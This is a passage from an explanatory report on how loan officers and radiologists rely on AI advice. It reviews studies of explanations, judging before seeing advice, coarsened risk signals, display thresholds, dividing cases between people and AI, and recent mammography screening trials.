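Explanations also raise trust, whether or not they improve decisions. In *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025), participants made 15 loan decisions with each AI system they used. Average trust on a five-point scale was 2.98 without an explanation, 3.51 with a basic one and 4.22 with an interactive one. The presence of an explanation influenced novices most, while experts were better at matching their trust to the AI's quality. A lender that surveyed newly hired officers might therefore conclude that an explanation had improved their decisions when it had only raised their trust.

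Dikmen and Burns (2022), in *The effects of domain knowledge on trust in explainable AI*, gave people knowledge of lending instead of more detail about the model. Participants, who were not experts, invested in a simulator of peer-to-peer lending, in which individuals lend to one another through a website. All had advice from an AI assistant, and some also had access to knowledge that expert decision-makers had identified as relevant. Those with this knowledge trusted the assistant less and relied on it less when it was wrong.

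It is less clear whether this helped them invest better. Dikmen and Burns report that overall investing performance did not change, but *A Cognitive Work Analysis Approach to Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Dikmen's 2022 doctoral thesis, reports that participants with the extra knowledge performed better. The thesis experiment had only 60 participants in three groups, so a modest gain could easily appear on one measure and not on another. Still, the reduction in over-reliance fits the field experiments, since these participants had something to check the AI's advice against.

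### When an explanation reveals unfair advice

People in the European experiment by Gaudeul and colleagues followed discriminatory advice as readily as fair advice, but they had little chance of noticing the difference. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan (2026) studied what people do when an explanation makes discrimination obvious. Participants acted as loan officers and used an AI's predictions of default risk to decide whether to approve real $10,000 loans from a private American lender. The study's registry entry, *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment*, describes a plan to recruit them on Prolific, a website for research participants, so they were probably not professional lenders.

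In Chan's study, participants were more likely to override the AI's recommendation when explanations showed that it penalised non-White or female borrowers. But when their bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the AI's predictions and avoided its explanations. They avoided the explanations less when Chan presented them as purely financial or hid the borrowers' demographics. Chan takes this as a sign of wilful ignorance, in which people avoid information that would make the profitable choice uncomfortable.

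Jung found that higher pay for good decisions closed a gender gap. The bias in that experiment was the officers' own, and it cost them money because they approved men who later defaulted. In Chan's experiment, the biased recommendation was the profitable one. Paying officers for repayment can discourage favouritism that causes losses, but it gives them no reason to correct discrimination that raises profits, and may even give them a reason not to look for it.

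In practice, explanations are also rarely so explicit. A model without any data on sex can still put women at a disadvantage through factors such as part-time work or the type of business. An officer would see "short working hours" on the list, which looks like an ordinary financial reason.

In another experiment, Chan found that people undervalued explanations even when these complemented information they already had and made their decisions more accurate. They failed to think through how an explanation would help them in different situations. If loan officers make the same mistake, they will ask for explanations too rarely, even where Lu and Zhang's results suggest explanations are most useful. A lender could avoid both this problem and wilful ignorance by showing explanations automatically, though officers could still skip them.

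### Reasons for applicants and reasons for reviewers

An officer reviewing a rejected loan application has to find out whether the model made a mistake, so the officer needs a different explanation from the applicant, who wants to know what to dispute or change. A lender that has to give rejected applicants reasons may still be tempted to show the officer the same text.

A rejection letter might give a low income and a recent late payment as the reasons. If the late payment belongs to someone else with the same name, the applicant will recognize the error at once, but the reviewer won't, because the letter still accurately describes the model's calculation.

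The letter also leaves out whatever counted in the applicant's favour. The market trader's letter would mention her low income but not her large deposits, so the reviewer would not see the contradiction that made the income figure suspicious.

A rejection letter also can't list information the model never had. For the German couple waiting for the husband's pension, "no income" would have accurately explained the negative assessment by the bank's system, but the letter would have left out the severance payment that made this reason irrelevant. Because lenders write these letters only for rejections, the letters don't help reviewers catch wrongful approvals.

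Much the same applies to smallest-change explanations. "You would have qualified for a loan of 8,000" is useful advice for someone who asked for 10,000. It shows the reviewer that the case was close, but not whether the model correctly rated the larger loan as too risky.

In *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms* (2021), consumers chose between explanations that varied in format, complexity and how specific the factors were. The results could help a lender write a clearer letter, but they don't show which explanations help a reviewer, because consumers can prefer one that omits what the reviewer needs.

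Large language models may make this problem worse. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* (2026) examines whether they can turn a list of factors into readable prose without distorting it, and calls their reliability at this an open question. Even an accurate paragraph could hide a useful clue. Healthy deposits and insufficient income look odd side by side in a list, but "Although her deposits are healthy, her income is insufficient for this loan" sounds like a considered judgement. He and colleagues did not test this directly, but they suggest that a language model's fluent answers make explanations seem more plausible, which could be why over-reliance increased.

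### Why inconsistency matters more than in imaging

A loan officer can't tell by looking at an applicant whether she will repay, whereas a radiologist can often see whether a rib is broken by looking where an AI has drawn a box. The officer can check whether the applicant's income figure is correct, but not whether the model gave it the right weight, and even a later default wouldn't settle that.

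The officer therefore has to look mainly for inconsistencies. Two factors on the list may conflict, as in the trader's case, or the list may conflict with the file or with what the applicant says in an interview. Radiologists can also look for conflicts between a heatmap and a written rationale, but they can then go back to the image.

A loan officer also needs more time to follow up an inconsistency than a radiologist needs to look at a box on an image. The officer may have to call an employer or request another bank statement, so following up is worthwhile in only a small share of cases. An officer who investigated every slightly surprising factor would have little time left for the cases where something was clearly wrong.

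Many errors produce no inconsistency for a loan officer to notice. If a borrower forges his accounts carefully, his income, deposits and tax payments will all agree. If a town's largest employer has announced that it will close since the model's data were collected, the model will underestimate the risk for nearly all applicants who work there, but their factor lists will look sensible. An officer who has heard the news can correct for this, but nothing in the explanations will prompt him to.

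## When and in what form to show the AI's advice

Besides adding an explanation to the AI's advice, a hospital or lender can change when the advice appears, how precisely it is stated, or what the user must do before accepting it. These changes are cheaper than building a better model, but most reduce one kind of error at the risk of adding another.

### Judging before seeing the advice

Cognitive forcing is an interface step that makes the user think before accepting advice. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" interrupt quick judgements. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos applied it to AI in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) by withholding information or making users commit to a judgement before they saw the AI's recommendation. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), cognitive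 forcing reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations did. Stricter versions led to better decisions, but users found them less pleasant to use.

*AI Watchdog* also cites a later, less encouraging study of psychiatric violence-risk decisions with 373 participants, in which three forcing steps failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations. They failed particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking, who presumably need them most.

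Judging first made little difference in Pesapane's experiment with altered AI categories. Six radiologists read 60 mammograms with altered categories, half in each order. AuntMinnieEurope reports that radiologists followed the altered category in 36.1% of readings when they saw it first, and gave up a correct judgement for it in 33.9% when they judged first. This difference may exaggerate the benefit of judging first, because the 33.9% is a share of all 180 judge-first readings, including those where the radiologist's own judgement was already wrong. If the radiologists were right at first in 80% of those readings, they gave up 61 of 144 correct judgements, or 42%.

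*Calibrated Coarsening* (Dreyfuss and Hoong, 2025) tested two changes to the order of steps with 149 American loan specialists (loan officers, underwriters and processors). In a random tenth of cases, the AI's advice appeared before the loan application instead of after it. In another random tenth, the specialists estimated the applicant's chance of repaying only after seeing both. Neither change moved the approval rate by more than about 2 percentage points, and both differences could be due to chance. Seeing the advice first could still affect how much specialists rely on it, because if they approved more of the applicants the AI rated highly and fewer of those it rated badly, the overall approval rate could stay the same.

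### When the first judgement becomes an anchor

Once a radiologist has entered a category, changing it means admitting a mistake, so she may look for reasons to keep it. She will then reject more of the AI's wrong advice, but also more of its correct advice. In the earlier 1,000-case example, people accepted 75% of the AI's useful corrections, kept 50% of the correct answers it contradicted, and finished with 890 correct decisions. Suppose that judging first makes them keep 70% of those correct answers but accept only 60% of the useful corrections. They gain 12 correct decisions by rejecting wrong advice but lose 24 by rejecting useful corrections, and finish with 878.

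The loan specialists' own estimates were hard to change. When a specialist put an applicant's chance of repaying on time at 33% or less, the final decision was right in only 58% to 59% of cases, whether the specialist then saw no AI advice, an exact score or a simplified one. In 35% to 41% of these cases, the specialist refused someone who in fact repaid. We can't tell whether entering an estimate first made the specialists stubborn, or whether they would have ignored the AI just as often without entering one.

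With a language model, the radiologist's first judgement can also influence the advice. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* reports that expertise can protect against a model's errors but can also anchor the exchange. A radiologist who describes a shadow to the model as a probable tumour may get her own opinion back and mistake it for independent confirmation.

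Judging first also takes longer, since the radiologist has to look at the scan again once the AI's result appears, but it may protect the radiologist in a lawsuit. Penn State Health News' *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026) describes an experiment in which mock jurors considered a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. They were almost 50% more likely to side with the patient if the radiologist had read the scan only once, after the AI's alert, than if he had also read it beforehand. Judging first reduced the blame even though the radiologist missed the bleed in both versions. Michael Bernstein, one of the researchers, discusses this trade-off between time and liability in AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026).

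### Advice in the worklist

AI advice can also reach the radiologist before she opens the image. At the German screening sites, a separate worklist tab presented the examinations the AI had tagged as normal one after another for quick reading. Eisemann and colleagues learned that some radiologists read all the tagged examinations in the AI-supported viewer and then switched to other software, without AI, for the rest. They switched because consensus conferences ran more smoothly when everyone had used the same viewer.

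The tag saved these radiologists time on the easy examinations. But the safety net works only in the AI-supported viewer, so they read the more suspicious examinations without the alerts that might have helped them catch a missed cancer. If the tag had appeared only after they opened an image, they could not have sorted their work this way, but they would have saved less time.

### Categories, probabilities and confidence figures

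When the AI suggests a category, a radiologist can put it straight into her report. But she has to accept or reject it as a whole, and it doesn't show her how close the AI was to choosing another one. Dratsch's study, which Sánchez calls the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias, used this kind of advice.

Categories can also hide small effects of AI advice. In *Concurrent AI-human interaction in prostate cancer MRI interpretation*, radiologists read prostate scans with AI results available during the reading. The AI had no significant overall effect on the categories they assigned using PI-RADS, the prostate counterpart of BI-RADS. But residents gave higher scores for the overall likelihood of cancer when they had the AI.

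A probability lets the user make small adjustments to her own estimate, but she has to work out how large they should be. Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists did this badly with CheXpert's predictions, especially those in the middle of the range.

Even a well-calibrated confidence figure can mislead a user about which advice to doubt. Suppose an AI reports pneumonia with 70% confidence in 100 patients, and 70 of them have it. Before seeing the AI's advice, the radiologist thought pneumonia likely in 50 of these patients, of whom 45 have it, and unlikely in the other 50, of whom 25 have it. The AI is therefore right only half the time when she disagrees with it, although its confidence figure is accurate across all 100 patients. A hospital that recorded radiologists' first judgements could calculate how often the AI is right when a radiologist disagrees with it, and show her that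 figure instead.

### Why less detail can help

Many lenders already see a few levels instead of a score. The underwriting software of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which buy mortgages from American lenders, gives results such as "Approve/Eligible" and "Refer", and the German banks' traffic light has three colours. Dreyfuss and Hoong developed a method, which they call calibrated coarsening, for deciding where the boundaries between such levels should lie.

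Someone who combines evidence correctly can never do better with less of it. But suppose a loan officer relies too much on her own opinion. She thinks an applicant has a 40% chance of repaying, and in her final estimate she gives this opinion 60% of the weight and the AI's score 40%. She approves the loan if her final estimate is above 50%. The AI has seen everything she has and its scores are accurate, so she would do best to follow it.

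If the AI's score is 60%, she arrives at 0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 60 = 48% and wrongly refuses the loan. Now suppose the screen shows only whether the score is above or below 50%. If the possible scores are 15%, 35%, 60% and 95%, equally common, those above 50% average 77.5%. She arrives at 0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 77.5 = 55% and approves. Her estimate for an applicant with a score of 95% falls from 62% to 55%, but she still approves that loan too.

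The table shows her final estimate for each score. She should refuse the applicants with scores of 15% and 35% and approve the other two.

| What the screen shows | Score 15% | Score 35% | Score 60% | Score 95% | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact score | 30% | 38% | 48% | 62% | 1 |
| Above or below 50% | 34% | 34% | 55% | 55% | 0 |
| Above or below 30% | 30% | 49% | 49% | 49% | 2 |
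| Above or below 70% | 39% | 39% | 39% | 62% | 1 |

Telling a lender only whether an applicant's score is above or below a boundary can be worse than showing her the exact score if the boundary is in the wrong place. For example, "above 30%" is such weak evidence in an applicant's favor that she refuses even the best applicant.

Even the right boundary makes some officers' decisions worse. Suppose another officer starts with an estimate of 25%. Seeing an exact score of 95% raises her estimate to 53%, so she approves. Seeing only "above 50%" raises it to 46%, so she refuses. Whether coarsening helps overall depends on how many decisions are like the first officer's and how many are like hers.

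Dreyfuss and Hoong prove that the best display has just two levels if the user combines evidence wrongly and the designer knows the user's own estimate in the case. Designers rarely know that estimate in practice. When they don't, Dreyfuss and Hoong recommend putting the boundary between the two levels where a lender who had only the AI's score would switch from refusing to approving. This is close to the best choice if moving the boundary slightly would hardly change which lenders follow the advice, and if those lenders see much the same kinds of applicant as other lenders do.

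If both mistakes are equally bad, the boundary is 50%. The lender in the earlier example had a cut-off of about 14% default risk, so its boundary would be about an 86% chance of repayment.

### The experiment with loan specialists

The 149 specialists had an average of 12 years' experience. Each first practised on ten applications without AI, then judged 50 more, ten under each of five conditions. In one condition they saw no AI advice, in another they saw the AI's exact estimate of the chance of repayment, and in the other three they saw only whether that estimate was above a boundary of 30%, 50% or 70%. The applications were simplified versions of real ones from the lender Home Credit, which knew whether each borrower had repaid on time. Correct approvals and correct refusals each earned 10 cents, so the theory favoured the 50% boundary.

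With the 50% boundary, the specialists were right 74% of the time, compared with 70% when they saw the exact score and 68% without AI. They were right 69% of the time with the 30% boundary and 67% with the 70% boundary, no better than with the exact score. The 50% boundary also saved about 3 seconds per application compared with the exact score. Adjusting for differences between the applications in each condition reduced its accuracy advantage over the exact score from 4 percentage points to 2.9.

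The 50% boundary helped most when the AI's score was between 34% and 66%. In these cases, specialists were right 66% of the time with the boundary, compared with 61% without AI and 58% with the exact score. The main improvement was that specialists refused fewer people who would have repaid. These mistakes made up about 15% of decisions with the exact score and 12% with the boundary.

Coarsening seems to have worked by reducing under-reliance. In a separate test, Dreyfuss and Hoong measured how much weight each specialist gave to AI information. Specialists who gave it less weight did better with the 50% boundary than with the exact score, while the others did about equally well with both.

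The experiment is the best evidence in lending for any of these interface choices, but it differs from ordinary lending because the specialists could not interview anyone, and the AI had all the information on the application. The AI alone would have been right 82% of the time, so anything that made the specialists follow it more closely was likely to help. The Zhejiang officers also had soft information. A bare "below 50%" could keep them from seeing that an applicant was just short of the boundary and that one good answer in the interview should tip the decision. Dreyfuss and Hoong say they are running further experiments in which people have private information.

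The result is also less certain for the 96 specialists recruited through LinkedIn and Indeed. When the analysis included only them, the adjusted advantage over the exact score fell to 1.8 points and could be due to chance. The researchers also cite a contrary finding by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) that coarse advice did not help online participants check facts.

Braghieri (2026), in *Paternalistic Information Design*, shows theoretically that coarsening information can sometimes correct biased judgement without reducing the information's value. But biased judgement is hardest to correct in the decisions where good information would be most valuable.

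A lender's staff might also dislike the display that helps them most. When offered a choice at the end, 69 of the specialists wanted the exact score, 45 a two-level signal and 35 no AI. Setting a different boundary for each person might work better still. Dreyfuss and Hoong used the specialists' past decisions to predict a further gain of 2.5 points if about 45% of the specialists got a boundary other than 50%. A follow-up trial, listed as ongoing in the AEA RCT Registry under *Optimising Signals in Human-AI Interaction*, tests this prediction. An update in the AEA RCT Registry (2025) set a target of 200 to 300 loan staff.

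### How suspicious a spot must be to get a mark

Imaging software also shows less detail than its scores contain when it marks only the spots that score above a display threshold. Lowering the threshold leaves fewer cancers unmarked, which reduces false reassurance, but produces more false alarms.

Suppose 10,000 women attend screening and 60 have cancer. The figures below are invented.

| | Low threshold | High threshold |
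|---|---|---|
| Women with cancer who get a mark | 58 | 48 |
| Women with cancer who get no mark | 2 | 12 |
| Healthy women who get a mark | 3,000 | 500 |

If radiologists find 90% of the marked cancers, and find the unmarked ones at the rates in Taib's experiment (39% with AI and 71% without), they would find about 53 cancers with the low threshold and 48 with the high one. With the high threshold, false reassurance would make them miss almost four cancers that they would have found alone, compared with fewer than one with the low threshold.

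If 3% of the falsely marked women are recalled for tests they would otherwise have avoided, the low threshold leads to 90 such recalls and the high one to 15. The low threshold therefore finds five more cancers but leads to 75 more recalls. If each marked examination takes 5 seconds longer to read, the low threshold also adds about three and a half hours.

The calculation assumes that radiologists treat marks the same way at both thresholds, which they may not. Only one marked woman in 53 has cancer at the low threshold, compared with one in 11 at the high one. Radiologists who keep seeing false marks may start to dismiss all marks.

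The best threshold also depends on who reads the images. The residents in the study by Kim and colleagues took false marks much more seriously than the specialists did, so a low threshold would cause more unnecessary follow-up when residents read the images. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening*, a study of eye photographs, suggests pairing a sensitive AI with readers who rarely call an image abnormal and considering a stricter threshold where false alarms matter more. But it did not test thresholds chosen for individual readers.

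A second reader doesn't reliably make up for a badly chosen threshold. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, radiologists reviewed the mammograms of 220 women after a first reading by either an AI or another radiologist. They corrected the AI's errors more often than the other radiologists'. But at the threshold the researchers chose, final accuracy was 80.8% when the AI read first and 85.0% when a radiologist did.

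### Reasons, partial help and second looks

Some systems ask users for a reason only when they disagree with the AI, which makes agreeing the easier option. Suppose, as in the earlier example about checking, that a right answer is worth five minutes of a loan officer's effort, and that writing a reason takes two. If she thinks the AI is wrong with probability *p*, disagreeing raises her chance of being right from 1 − *p* to *p*. The note is worth writing only if

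5 × (2*p* − 1) > 2,

which means that *p* must be above 70%. Without the note, she would disagree whenever *p* was above 50%. Requiring a note for agreement as well would bring her back to 50%, at the cost of two minutes on every case.

Radiologists may already have a legal reason to agree with the AI. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that AI hurt a radiologist's defence in mock trials when it had found something the radiologist had missed. If a hospital also demands a written reason for dismissing the AI's mark, radiologists may recommend follow-up just to avoid writing one.

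No experiment described here tests the effect of requiring radiologists or loan officers to give reasons for their decisions. The Zhejiang officers, who must give reasons for every loan, added more profit where they wrote long notes, but they may have written more because they had learned more. ASU News reports that the loan officers in the microlending experiment did better when they were encouraged to evaluate the AI critically. But that experiment varied the information and explanations they received, so it doesn't show that requiring reasons would have the same effect.

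Another approach is to give the user only part of the AI's solution, so that she has to finish it herself. In a study cited in *AI Watchdog*, people accepted fewer wrong answers when they saw a partial solution than when they saw no explanation, and fewer still when they saw a complete solution. This fits the argument that people check advice when checking is easy, because a user with a partial solution has to work out the rest before she can check anything.

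Extra steps can also do harm. In Raees and Papangelis's review of 22 experiments, a change such as an explanation or a new interface improved appropriate reliance in seven, made reliance worse in five and had no clear effect in six.

Extra steps take less time overall if they appear only when the person and the AI disagree. The German safety net, which works this way, interrupted radiologists in fewer than 1 in 100 examinations in the AI group. It helped them find some cancers, though most of the women they recalled after an alert did not have cancer. A second look prompted by disagreement can't catch an error that the radiologist and the AI both make.

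A lender could copy the idea by having officers record a decision after the interview and before they see the model's recommendation. It would then ask for a second look only where the two differ. Officers could not use the model's report to choose interview questions unless the lender showed them the factors before the interview and held back only the recommendation.

The table compares these choices. "None" means that no study described here tested the choice in that profession.

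| Choice | Error it can reduce | Error it can add | Evidence in radiology | Evidence in lending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging before seeing the advice | Over-reliance | Under-reliance, if the first judgement becomes an anchor | Weak: six radiologists, little difference between the orders | Weak: no clear change in approvals, reliance not compared |
| "Normal" tag in the worklist | None; it saves time | Errors of omission | Weak: reading times and radiologists' own accounts | None |
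| Suggested category | Under-reliance | Over-reliance, especially among less experienced readers | Moderate for the harm: several small experiments | None |
| Exact probability | Over-reliance, because users can adjust partway | Under-reliance and double counting | Moderate: one large experiment, no average gain | Moderate: one experiment, no clear gain over no AI |
| Confidence figure | Over-reliance on doubtful advice | Over-reliance where the user and the AI disagree | Weak: never tested separately | None |
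| Two levels with a calculated boundary | Under-reliance | Over-reliance where the officer has soft information | None | Moderate: one randomised experiment, without interviews |
| Lower display threshold | Errors of omission | Errors of commission | Indirect: experiments on missed and false marks | None |
| Reasons for agreement and disagreement | Over-reliance | None known; it costs time on every case | None | Weak: longer notes went with higher profit |
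| Partial solution | Over-reliance | Over-reliance, compared with a complete solution | None | None |
| Second look only on conflict | Errors of omission | Errors of commission | Moderate: large study of routine screening, not randomised | None |

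## Which cases to give to a person, to the AI or to both

However a hospital or lender displays the AI's advice, the person who sees it has to decide how much to trust it. Dividing the cases limits this problem, because the AI decides some alone, a person decides others alone, and the two decide only the rest together. This keeps people from over-relying on the AI in the cases they decide alone, but nobody is there to correct its errors in the cases it decides alone, so how the cases are sorted matters a lot.

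### A rule for dividing the cases

Agarwal and colleagues used their chest X-ray experiment to work out the best division of labour between radiologists and CheXpert. Their rule looks only at the AI's prediction. For each predicted probability, it compares the AI alone, a radiologist alone and a radiologist who sees the prediction, and picks whichever has the lowest value of

*m* × *V* + *C*.

Here *V* is the expected harm from errors, counted in missed findings. A false alarm counts as half a missed finding, as it did for the median radiologist. *m* is the dollar cost of one missed finding, and *C* is the cost of the reader's time. The researchers set *C* at $10 per patient for a radiologist, with or without the AI's prediction, and at zero for the AI.

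Suppose the AI makes the same prediction for each of 100 patients. In this invented example, errors do as much harm as 4 missed findings if the AI decides, 2 if a radiologist decides without seeing the prediction, and 3 if she decides after seeing it.

| Who decides | Harm per 100 patients | Cost per patient if a missed finding costs $200 | Cost per patient if it costs $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 4 | $8 | $40 |
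| Radiologist alone | 2 | $14 | $30 |
| Radiologist with AI | 3 | $16 | $40 |

Paying for a radiologist's time is worthwhile once a missed finding costs more than $500. Whatever a missed finding costs, a radiologist using AI does worse than one working alone, because she takes just as long and her errors do more harm.

### Why the rule seldom chooses a radiologist with AI

The real results for airspace opacity followed a similar pattern. Predictions below 20% helped radiologists, but CheXpert alone did even better and took none of their time. In the middle of the range, radiologists did better than CheXpert, and they tended to do better when they didn't see its prediction. The rule therefore gives most of the clear cases to the AI and most of the doubtful ones to a radiologist without AI.

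If a missed finding costs less than $100, the AI decides almost every case. If a missed finding costs a great deal, radiologists are involved in 51% of cases and read most of those without AI. At the cost per missed finding where errors do the least harm, dividing cases this way saves $4.90 of the $10 per patient, and errors still do less harm than when radiologists work alone, which did as much harm as 12.4 missed findings per 100 patients.

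If radiologists combined evidence perfectly, the rule would give them the AI's prediction in every case they read. The AI would still decide 21% of cases alone if a missed finding cost $10,000, because the radiologist would have reached the same decision. Withholding the prediction helps only because people make a mistake in how they use it, so it would do harm if training or long experience corrected that mistake.

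The calculation also assumes that radiologists would read X-rays as they did in the experiment. A radiologist who knows she gets only the doubtful cases may expect disease more often and start to see more of it. And the rule deals with only one finding at a time. An X-ray with a 2% probability of airspace opacity may still show a broken rib, and if someone has to look for the rib anyway, leaving the opacity to the AI saves little work. Agarwal and colleagues say the approach suits cases where the treating doctor is clearly asking about one condition.

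The rule would probably also send more cases to people if the other participants' readings were the standard, since CheXpert did not outperform most radiologists by that measure.

### Rajpurkar and Topol's case for separate roles

Pranav Rajpurkar, a Harvard AI researcher who also worked on the CheXpert experiment, and Eric Topol, a physician at Scripps Research, made a broader argument in a 2025 editorial. According to RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025), they think radiologists ignore some good advice and over-rely on some bad advice because they don't know when to trust the AI and when to trust themselves. Clear roles would spare them the choice. They propose three models:

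- In the *AI-first* model, the AI does the opening part of the work, such as preparing the patient's clinical context from electronic records, and the radiologist then interprets the images.
- In the *doctor-first* model, the radiologist starts the diagnosis, and the AI helps with tasks such as writing the report and recommending follow-up.
- In the *case allocation* model, the AI handles some cases entirely, radiologists handle others, and the two share the rest.

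A hospital could use more than one of these models. Rajpurkar and Topol give the example of a trauma centre that uses the AI-first model for chest X-rays overnight and the doctor-first model when it teaches residents. They want pilot programmes to test the models in real clinics.

Only case allocation resembles the delegation rule. The other two models divide the work within a case, so the person still depends on the AI's part. If the AI's summary of the records leaves out a recent operation, the radiologist can make an error of omission, much as she might if the software failed to mark a tumour.

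An AI like CheXpert doesn't use the clinical history, so if it clears a scan alone, nobody compares the image with a note that the patient has been coughing blood for a month. A hospital could avoid leaving such patients' scans to the AI alone, but a person or other software would first have to read the notes.

An AI can also miss rare diseases that it wasn't trained to recognise. CheXpert's training covered 14 common findings, so a patient with a disease outside that list may get low scores on all 14, just like a healthy patient. Such misses barely change average accuracy. If one patient in 10,000 has a disease and the AI misses it every time, its overall accuracy falls by a hundredth of a percentage point.

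It is less clear whether people would stay alert. If the AI takes away two thirds of the mammograms, and nearly all of those are normal, cancer becomes about three times as common among the rest. That should help the people reading them, because people miss fewer targets when targets are common. Cancer would be rare among the cleared examinations, and so easier to miss for anyone asked to check them. In the German study, radiologists' referrals led to 20 cancer diagnoses among roughly 154,000 examinations that the AI had tagged as normal, or one in about 7,700. A radiologist who read 150 of these a week would find about one cancer a year.

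### The Swedish trial

MASAI, the randomised Swedish trial, used the AI's score to allocate radiologists' time but left every decision to a radiologist. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that radiologists did 44% less reading. They also found more cancers, 6.4 per 1,000 women compared with 5.0 under ordinary double reading, according to the position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

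The trial's main outcome was interval cancer. Doctors diagnosed 82 such cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other, or 1.55 and 1.76 per 1,000 women. Gommers and colleagues put the ratio of the two rates at 0.88, with a margin of error from 0.65 to 1.18. They had decided beforehand that AI support would pass if they could rule out an increase of 20% or more, which they narrowly did. They couldn't rule out that AI support made no difference to interval cancers, so Lund University's headline, "Fewer missed cancer cases", somewhat overstates the result.

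The evidence that AI support raised sensitivity is stronger. The gain appeared across ages and breast densities. It also appeared for invasive cancers, but not for in-situ cancers, which haven't spread into the surrounding tissue.

Detection rose by 1.4 cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only about 0.2, so most of the extra cancers probably wouldn't otherwise have been found within two years. Finding them sooner may still have helped, although a few might never have caused harm. The position paper takes the gain as a sign of real benefit because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes.

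None of this shows how often radiologists relied on the AI too much. The 82 interval cancers may include visible tumours that a radiologist overlooked after seeing a score of 3 and relaxing, but they may also include tumours that no one could have seen. Even if a review of the original mammograms separated the two, it wouldn't show which visible tumours a radiologist alone would also have overlooked.

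The trial also used one AI system and one type of mammography machine, and The Straits Times' *AI screening helps catch aggressive breast cancers earlier, Swedish trial finds* notes that its radiologists were mostly experienced. Less experienced radiologists are often easier to mislead, so a programme with many of them could get a worse result. Gommers told reporters that the trial does not support replacing health professionals with AI.

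### The German study

PRAIM, the German study by Eisemann and colleagues, was larger but not randomised. Its comparison group was the examinations for which neither reader chose the AI-supported viewer. The European position paper cites an 18% higher detection rate with AI and a 20% higher chance that a recalled woman had cancer.

Letting radiologists choose when to use the viewer makes the comparison harder to interpret. Those who used it mainly for examinations tagged as normal put more easy cases in the AI group, which would have made its detection rate look too low. The researchers could adjust for this because the AI had rated every examination, including those in the comparison group. But a rating doesn't capture everything a radiologist might have noticed before choosing the viewer.

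PRAIM gives some idea of what would happen if nobody read the tagged examinations. The programme would have avoided thousands of consensus referrals but missed the 20 cancers found through them, about a tenth as many as the safety net's alerts helped radiologists find. On these figures, a programme that adopted both automatic clearing and the safety net would probably find more cancers than one that adopted neither. The figures exclude tagged cancers that the radiologists also missed, but automatic clearing would not have added to those misses.

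The study does not show how much radiologists relied on the "normal" tag. If they hardly looked at the tagged images, an attentive reader would have found more than the 20 cancers, and clearing these examinations automatically would miss those additional cancers too.

### Mammograms that no radiologist reads

The Spanish trial *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026) tested automatic clearing on mammograms from 31,301 women. Each woman's mammograms went through both ordinary double reading and a process that used AI. In the AI process, examinations the AI classified as low risk counted as normal without anyone reading them, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support.

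The second process reduced the radiologists' workload by 63.6% and raised detection from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women. It also raised the recall rate by 14.8%, from 4.8% to 5.5% according to Allegretto in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*. Allegretto writes that the increase stayed within the trial's limit, but according to the trial's abstract, it exceeded that limit.

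For every 1,000 women, the AI process found one more cancer and recalled seven more women than ordinary reading, which recalled 48 women to find six or seven cancers. The number of recalls per cancer found was therefore about the same. The increases came from ordinary mammography. With tomosynthesis, which builds a layered picture of the breast from several X-rays, recall and detection both stayed about the same.

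Two radiologists also read every examination in the usual way, so they could find cancers in examinations that the AI had wrongly cleared. Cancers that both processes missed appear in neither detection rate, and counting them requires follow-up. We also can't learn much about over-reliance from the trial. No one can over-rely on the AI in a cleared examination, and for the others we can't tell why recalls went up. The AI's marks may have alarmed the readers, or the readers may have become more suspicious because they knew the easiest normal cases had been removed.

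Most of the other evidence on automatic clearing comes from running AI on old images. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a systematic review, found that the AI removed 20% to 70% of examinations in such studies. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes a Norwegian analysis of 30,724 tomosynthesis examinations. Sending only those with high AI scores to a radiologist would have cut reading by about 70% and missed 2.7% of the cancers the programme found. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* concluded from research up to 2025 that the evidence needed to let AI replace the radiologist was still missing. The Spanish trial provides some of that evidence, but it tested only one AI system and has no long-term outcomes.

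On paper, the financial case for removing readers is already strong. *Economic evaluation of artificial intelligence for cancer detection* modelled the British programme using quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), which count a year of life in poorer health as less than a full year. Compared with current practice, replacing both readers with AI saved £160 per woman, while adding AI to both readers cost an extra £73. Adding AI gave each woman only 0.00014 more QALYs than replacing the readers, which is worth £2.80 at the model's £20,000 per QALY, against a cost difference of about £233. The ranking therefore depends almost entirely on what readers cost. Similarly, Agarwal's rule gives nearly every case to CheXpert when a missed finding is given little weight.

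A programme can also keep all its human readers and separate their work from the AI's. In the British study *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, the radiologists who made the normal screening decision could not see the AI's result. If they decided against recall but the AI had flagged the case for recall, two or three senior readers reviewed it again, this time with the regions the AI had marked.

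Larger trials are coming. *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (CNA, 2026) reports that the English trial is set to involve nearly 700,000 women over three years. An American trial listed by the National Cancer Institute will randomly assign 3D mammograms to be read with or without AI. It will also examine which characteristics of radiologists are associated with better results, which could show whether the benefits of AI depend on the radiologist's experience.

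### A referral band for loans

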